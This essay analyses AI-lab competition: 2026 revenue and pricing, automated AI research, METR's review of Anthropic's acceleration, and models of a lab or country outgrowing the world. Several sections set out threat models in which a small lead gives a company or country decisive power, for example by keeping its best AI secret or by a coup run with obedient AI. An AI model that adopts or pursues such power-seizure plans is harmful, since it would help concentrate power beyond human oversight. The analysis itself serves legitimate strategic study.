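Some companies give their models away because they make their money elsewhere. Meta released its Llama models while making its money from advertising, and Amazon probably gains when cheap models increase demand for the computers it rents out. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in October 2026, as The Next Web reported. Neither Ergo nor Large 4 has taken the lead, and the best open-weight models are still months behind the frontier. Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge for ordinary work but have little effect on the price of tasks that only the best models can do.

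Prices have fallen steeply. OpenAI cut the price of generating text by 92% in the twenty months after GPT-4's release, and in the summer of 2026 it cut the price of its Terra model by 80%, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic has cut its prices much less. Cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of the third quarter's total. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Premium Pricing Is at Risk, JPMorgan Analysts Say* (2025), analysts doubted that the company could keep charging about eight times as much as Google and OpenAI. A year later its quarterly revenue had grown more than tenfold, and its best model still cost about four times as much per task as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The two ratios measure different things, but customers are willing to pay a large premium for quality, which they would not do under pure Bertrand competition.

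### What happened to revenue in 2026

If the market were tipping towards one firm, the leader's share of sales should keep rising. The table compares the two largest independent laboratories. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its first-half revenue minus its second-quarter revenue. OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from Sacra's *OpenAI*, and its third-quarter figure applies the 50% growth reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

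| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 55% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 37% |
| Third | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 37% |

Anthropic took the lead very quickly, then grew no faster than OpenAI in the following quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

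The table probably overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't. Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales projected over a year, would be about $70 billion by Anthropic's method instead of $50 billion. If the same ratio held for the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

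OpenAI struggled in the autumn. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below its internal target. Some early users disliked GPT-6.2, and Google's Neon was becoming more popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models, so Neon's gains there are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

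OpenAI's flat revenue fits both sides of the argument. A disappointing model stopped the growth of the company that had started the boom, so being first had not protected it. But its revenue didn't fall. According to Landymore, insiders said that customers had not increased their spending, which suggests that many stayed with OpenAI. Inertia may protect a company's existing sales while competitors win most of the new ones, and in a market growing this fast, a company can lose its lead that way without losing many customers.

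Investors have also kept more than one company in competition. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the current rate, so the company can survive several weak models. But its backers are less eager than they were, and it has had trouble completing a $20 billion round. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* put its compute commitments at $600 billion, which it can meet only if revenue starts growing again or investors cover the difference.

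Early internet platforms lost money for years before most failed and a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Two years of changing leaders in AI don't rule out the same outcome, but they are evidence against the claim that whoever is ahead at a given moment will stay ahead.

### If the best models were not for sale

Most of the forces that help followers depend on the leader selling its best models. If the leader kept them for internal use, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, customers could not compare them with alternatives or bargain over their price, and competitors could not distil them. The companies would compete for customers using only older models.

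A laboratory that stopped selling would need another way to pay for training. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 exceeded its whole compute bill by more than $7 billion, while serving customers took less than a third of its compute. Stopping sales would have freed that share for research but ended the income that paid for all of its compute. Selling therefore currently helps a laboratory stay at the frontier, and one that stopped while its competitors kept selling would risk running out of money before they did.

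That calculation would change once a model earned more by working for its owner than for customers, for example by running the laboratory's own drug company or trading firm. The laboratory might also use the model to speed up its own research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that this is the core of its business plan. Investors or a government could fund the laboratory while it waited for returns. The natural monopoly argument would then matter less, since it concerns the cost of serving a market that the laboratory had left.

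Secrecy would not be enough to produce a single winner. Two or three laboratories could each have a similar model that they did not sell, and researchers who changed jobs would take ideas with them. A laboratory that kept its model internal would also get no data from outside users. But followers would have to rely on their own research, hiring and theft, and customers could no longer end a company's lead by switching suppliers.

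## Could automated AI research make a small lead permanent?

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. But a rival progressing at the same rate would still reach each level a few months after the leader, so the lead in time would not necessarily grow. It would become permanent only if the leader used those months to do something its rival could not undo, or kept progressing faster than its rival.

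### When AI speeds up its own improvement

AI improves through more and better chips and through better methods for training and running models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year. People found those methods, but if AI systems did the work, each improvement would also make those systems more productive researchers, and progress could speed up without new chips.

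Suppose that a company has a fixed number of chips and that AI does all of its research. Whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. If it takes d times as much, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ 2

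If d is 1.5, the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last one, but the company does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes three quarters as long. If d is 2, each doubling takes as long as the last. The first doubling in the table takes a year.

| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
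| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

In the first row, an endless series of doublings would take only 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. Real software would reach some limit before then, but the model doesn't predict where.

The general formula, which economists use for research of all kinds, is:

g = c × R^λ ÷ S^β

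Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency S, R is the amount of research, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. When AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to S, so g grows in proportion to S^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1. In the table λ is 1, and the three rows have an r of about 1.7, 1 and 0.76. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls accelerating progress "foom" and slowing progress "fizzle", terms it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

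Researchers can estimate r only from periods when people did the research, and a fairly small error would move a forecast from one row of the table to another. They also disagree about how much progress would be limited by the supply of chips, which are needed to test new ideas. Suppose that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research output is the square root of labour × compute. With a fixed number of chips, twice the labour produces only √2, or 1.41, times as much research. Progress then accelerates only if d is below 1.41, and the company in the first row would slow down. But better software may also let the company run the same experiment on fewer chips. If each doubling of efficiency also halved the number of chips needed per experiment, research output would double after all. The effect of a fixed chip supply depends heavily on whether experiments on small models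 can still reveal which methods will work on the largest ones.

As long as AI does only part of the work, people also limit how fast research can go. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that faster programming can raise output only up to a fixed ceiling if other work is a strict bottleneck. Researchers who spend half their time on other work could at most double their output, even if programming became instant. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with these assumptions.

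### What a three-month lead is worth

If two companies follow the same path, the leader's advantage in ability is:

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If ability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's AI 2^(3 ÷ 12), or 1.19, times as able as the follower's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2³, or eight, times as able. In both cases the follower reaches the leader's present level in three months. If the leader's progress levelled off, the follower would catch up three months later.

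Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that such a lead could be enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo accepted the gradualists' forecast that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are common among technology companies. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

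Gradualists objected that no project could out-invent everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would only need to keep more discoveries secret than any single rival, because every project can use published discoveries but only the leader can use the ones it keeps secret. He added that investors could fund the leader for years while it sold little, and that spies would not work 10 to 100 times faster just because researchers did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb.

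Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later acknowledged a mistake in the original essay, which had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If everyone starts to discover ideas ten times as fast, the rival needs only about five weeks to find those 100, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

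If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lead in time stays constant. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time does not. Published research acts like a strong wind behind both cars, and if most progress comes from it, the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong, but still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

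One commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. The answer probably varies with what the leader wants to do. An eightfold advantage could immediately help the leader search a rival's software for weaknesses or design the next AI. It would matter less for anything that requires construction or slow experiments. A factory takes longer than three months to build however good the plans are, and by then the follower could have drawn up the same plans.

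*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) applied similar reasoning to today's companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. Cotra argued that if AI greatly accelerated research, a company with a few months' lead could soon have systems so much stronger than any others that people would have to rely on the company's own AI to protect them from it. The police and the armed forces would depend on the company too. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons.

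Cotra's argument works even if the lead in time never grows, but it requires very fast progress and a government that doesn't step in. A commenter thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models a week after Cotra's essay appeared, so a company could not count on officials not to intervene for three months. But officials would have to realise in time what the company had, which would be difficult if it had kept its best model secret.

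### What could lengthen or shorten the lead

A lead in time grows if the leader does more research than the follower at the same stage, for example because it has more compute. Suppose one company's doublings last 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and a competitor starts at the same time and level but does 25% more research each month. The competitor completes each doubling in 80% of the time, so it finishes the fourth 6.6 months earlier.

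A lasting advantage in compute could matter more than an early lead of a few months in research. Different companies can hold these two advantages. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic later had the better public model. The company ahead in research could try to gain an advantage in compute too, by buying more chips with the money its AI earned.

Followers can catch up as the leader's advances spread, and theft could close the gap especially fast. If ability doubles every month, a follower three months behind trails by a factor of eight. If that follower steals the leader's latest model and needs a month to get it running, the gap falls to a factor of two. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if a company trained an AI superhuman at AI research in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe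 and maybe the model's weights. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo.

A follower that steals the leader's model but has fewer chips can run fewer copies of it, and so does less research with it. The stolen model also goes out of date as quickly as any other. If the follower cannot improve the model on its own, it has to keep stealing new ones, and the leader may tighten its security after the first theft.

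A company three months behind the leader will probably automate most of its research about three months after the leader does. From then on, the leader is competing against slightly older AI systems instead of human researchers, and its lead, measured in months, stops growing unless it has more compute or better secrets.

### How fast is Anthropic accelerating?

METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

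METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

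The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

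Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the kind of hoarding that Kokotajlo described in 2019. The redactions also mean that the public learns late how fast a laboratory is moving. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

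A company needs far more than twice the research labour to double its overall rate of progress. If training compute and software each contributed half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, it takes nine times the labour to produce three times the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gets a range of four to nine from this kind of calculation, then settles on roughly ten because improvements become harder to find as progress speeds up.

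Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people find it hard to judge how much faster AI makes them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

METR's results changed some forecasts a great deal. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large in November 2026 had been less than 4%. All of the forecasters now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

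Anthropic's acceleration may have a more ordinary explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress had already doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through problems step by step. Anthropic's public models show a similar change only in late 2025. The same change in training methods may have doubled each company's rate of progress once, a year later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If so, Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI's earlier jump, and its acceleration is not evidence of a feedback loop that will stop competitors from catching up.

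The main evidence on the other side comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards, but argues that the company's internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well. That pattern would allow for a feedback loop, but a weaker one than the headline figure suggests.

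Even at METR's central estimate, the effect on a lead is modest so far. Anthropic's score has recently risen by about 29 points a year, so a three-month lead amounts to about 7 points, compared with about 4 at the earlier rate. A rival that accelerated just as much would still be three months behind.

### OpenAI's models and the public record

The most striking sign of acceleration at OpenAI is the faster fall in its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

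AI may not have caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the line is steep because OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, released the results of two years of ordinary human research at once around March 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability did not show the same break. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

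Loss also does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve in reply to OpenAI. But a model's loss depends on the text it predicts, so OpenAI's loss on its own code cannot show how far OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

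METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR found that horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At this pace, a company with a three-month lead would have a model that could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's (2^(3 ÷ 3.6)), a substantial advantage but well short of a factor of eight. METR tested public models, so the gap between the companies' best internal systems could be larger or smaller.

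In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would finish 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

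### Reasons to expect slower progress

AI is much better at research tasks that a computer can grade than at other research tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by these failures, but thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If AI remains weak at choosing research directions, human judgement will limit the speed of research, as Kwa's ceiling implies. The weakness may not last, since METR also found models improving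 on tasks that are hard to score.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, while drug development and particle physics depend on slow or expensive experiments. People and institutions would also be hard to speed up, so they would lag behind the technology.

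Slow institutions delay work inside an AI laboratory less than they delay work elsewhere. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter in only six months, and the company didn't have to persuade customers or regulators first. Institutions would slow the leader more when it tried to turn better AI into wealth or power, because it would have to work with customers, suppliers and officials who move at their usual speed. Meanwhile, its rival would need only three months to catch up.

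## Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

A country that led in AI might eventually produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone. This would require economic growth to accelerate and other countries to copy the leader's technology too slowly to keep up. Most economists doubt that AI will speed up growth that much, and the leader could probably prevent copying only by giving up profitable trade. In a 2026 RAND model, a lead could also keep growing through ordinary investment, although nearly all of the most extreme results assumed AI that helps improve itself.

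### Steady and accelerating growth

Tom Davidson's tentative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this is possible. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay. In recent history, economies have grown at roughly steady rates, doubling their output about every 30 years. If the US economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow by 3% a year, the US economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

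AGI could change this. A country that gets richer today can buy more machines, but it cannot quickly get more workers. If AI and robots could do every job, the country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce still more output, and its growth rate would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Suppose that after t years the leader's output is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t).

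| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

The follower is always exactly one year behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. But the leader starts with 10% more output than the follower and ends up with a hundred times as much. The ratio of their outputs doesn't pass 2 until the tenth year, so a government that watched only that ratio would have little warning.

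The formula also predicts infinite output in year 10, which is impossible. If growth stopped at some physical limit, the follower would reach the same limit a year after the leader. The leader would have one year to make its dominance last.

Davidson's example starts with a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

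Growth this fast probably requires AI to do nearly everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier economic work finding that rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks lag. If AI could design a thousand factories a day but people still had to build them, the speed of construction would limit growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which production generates data, data allows more automation, and the extra output pays for more capital. In that model, data and capital together make output grow without bound in finite time, but either alone produces only finite growth.

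### Trade and the 50% threshold

In the example, each country grows alone. But countries that trade share the benefits of one another's growth, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while other countries continued, the rest of the world would outgrow it.

A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the US share would be about 73%. But Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a tiny share, so it's weak evidence about what a country that already produces a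 quarter of the world's output could do in a few years.

An alliance might reach the threshold sooner. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% of world output, though they would lose that majority if Australia left.

No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about printing circuits before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months. It might accept that temporary loss in exchange for lasting dominance, but its government would have to stay in power until the recovery. The leader could instead withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal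 to negotiate better terms.

An alliance that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its members. If 51 of 100 equal actors could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Actors who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thought a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. One commenter doubted that a government could do this if a small elite owned most of the wealth, because the population it draws its strength from would be relatively poor.

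### How fast could others copy?

The objection Davidson found most convincing is that the leader has to discover each technology, while followers can often copy it. Japan and China did this when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, a published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also distil any model that is for sale and take apart any robot they can buy.

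Trade would spread technology in another way. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American AI company might earn the most by teaching German workers to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany, and the German government could tax the output.

Early data on AI use partly fit this picture. Anthropic (2025) found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and Canada 2.9 times as much. Neither country builds the leading models. But the figure was only 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, and Anthropic warned that AI could reverse the recent trend of poorer countries catching up. These figures cover only Claude, so they don't measure how widely each country uses AI overall.

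*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it could do more of its own research. These figures come from inputs Gan chose to illustrate a scenario, not from measurements, but they suggest that blocking copying would hold back a follower with few chips much more than one with many.

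Davidson concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies, including sales to other democracies. Davidson thought this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, using obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

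A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that the leader would need little effort to stay ahead because rivals' engineers would reverse-engineer its products at human speed. If they took a year to copy a product while the leader progressed at a hundred times the normal rate, their copy would be behind by a century of normal progress. The commenter added that leaks would become rarer once AI systems had replaced the employees who might leak.

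Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with invention. The commenter answered that in a very fast intelligence explosion, AI six months behind the leader's would be far too weak to help. Davidson agreed that this was plausible, but pointed out that software progress must level off eventually. Followers would then have equally good AI within months, and they could catch up if the leader still needed years to build its robots and factories.

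They disagreed mainly about how fast physical capital can grow. The commenter expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful capital before the others got similar AI. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether the stock of robots and factories could double in less than three months, even with very advanced AI. Nobody has observed an economy grow anywhere near this fast, so neither has much evidence for their guess.

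### Rival sellers, embargoes and attacks

Competition inside the leading country would make its technology harder to contain. If two American AI projects were equally good, German companies could buy from whichever would sell to them and use its AI to copy other American products. A single project that sold AI to everyone and left product development to others would also have reason to sell to them. But if one company both built the best AI and developed the new products, helping foreigners copy those products would hurt its own business. The commenter expected few sellers and thought superintelligent systems would be good at coordinating to keep most of the profit.

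Davidson replied that a company with a monopoly might outgrow other American companies as well as foreign ones. If there is no monopoly, it isn't clear why American companies should share in the boom while ASML and TSMC do not. Both have something the leader badly needs. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower. The commenter suggested that the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or steal its data. Davidson answered that much of what ASML knows is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection, and that replacing its factories would take many months even with far better AI.

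Other countries could also refuse to supply raw materials. The commenter thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. An embargo might come too late if the leader already had the mines and factories to start a robot economy. The commenter conceded that Israel's lead might not last six months, because the United States has so much more compute that it would catch up quickly.

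Rivals might use force before the leader got that far. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in a simple game between the United States and China, although both would grow faster if they cooperated.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that a country could control others by outgrowing them. The United States already has an economy about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but it cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that the essay should have dealt with this, but replied that such a large economic lead would eventually bring the technology to disarm nuclear-armed countries.

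### Space and the single company

An economic lead would be temporary if growth eventually stopped and everyone else caught up. Davidson suggested that the leader could make it permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output when large-scale industry in space became possible might take 90% of the solar system's energy and materials. Other countries could later match its technology, but it would already have claimed those resources.

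It's less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw the danger and raced to claim their share. It could take nearly everything only if arriving first gave it a very large advantage.

Davidson also considered whether one company could outgrow the world, and found this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse trades that help its rivals. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would have:

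$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The starting sum is large but not absurd compared with what the biggest technology companies already spend on data centres. The doubling time is much harder to believe. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about one year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

Davidson later decided that the nine months should start when the software intelligence explosion ends, because the company would keep its advantage in AI until then and could use better AI to design its robots. The later start made the scenario more plausible, but Davidson would still bet against it. The company would also have to keep the government from intervening while building an industrial base that could supply an army.

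### How a lead could grow through investment

Davidson's argument starts from accelerating growth in each economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models when the gap between two economies will shrink or grow. In this RAND model, a decisive economic advantage is a lead that will keep widening, whatever its current size. The term describes the leader's capacity to dominate and doesn't imply that the leader wants to.

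The model follows three gaps between leader and follower: the quality of their technology (x), how widely they deploy AI (z), and their hardware capacity (h). It measures them in logarithms, so equal steps represent equal ratios. Once the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

change in h = λh·h + μ·(income gap)

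A negative λ means a gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. At λx = −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The other three parameters help the leader. The leader learns how to build better AI as its AI is used more widely (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

If λx is positive, better technology directly speeds up the leader's further progress, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma's more surprising result is that the lead can keep growing even when every λ is negative. With plenty of hardware, this happens if:

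βρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it. The right side, which is positive because both λs are negative, is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps.

If deployment outruns hardware, the leader can't use AI as widely as it wants. Progress then depends on the hardware gap instead of the deployment gap, and the lead keeps growing if:

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

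The loop now depends on income, which buys hardware. More hardware allows wider use, wider use improves the technology, and better technology raises income again. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the follower cannot afford to buy its way out of the same shortage. Both tests assume that investment responds quickly. If hardware were plentiful, slow investment would delay divergence but not prevent it.

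Sytsma describes several illustrative cases. The table applies both tests to three of them.

| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625: converges | 0.0005 < 0.06: converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225: diverges | 0.01 < 0.015: converges |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04: diverges | 0.09 > 0.02: diverges |

In the "stable gap" case, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. Under the first test, the lead grows without limit because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is greater than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Under the second, the lead shrinks because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015. The same economies can therefore diverge or converge depending on whether chips are scarce.

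Deployment soon outruns hardware in this case, so the second test applies. But solving the equations shows that the slowest-closing part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve, which is why the gap persists over 20 years in Sytsma's simulation. A follower in this position would eventually catch up, but perhaps too late to influence how the leader used its advantage.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. About 21% of the runs converged. In 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. The other 28% were diverging but had not reached that ratio.

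If two actors start with equal incomes, the leader's income has to grow about 26% a year relative to the follower's to become a hundred times larger in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its yearly hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire yearly income.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share that converged stayed near 20%. In this model, feedback determines whether a lead grows, and the head start mostly affects how large it gets by year 20.

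Technology was self-reinforcing, with a positive λx, in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 runs reached it more slowly through reinvestment in hardware, and only two reached it through the loop between deployment and better technology. That loop usually ran into a shortage of hardware before the gap grew that large.

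### Why the percentages are not probabilities

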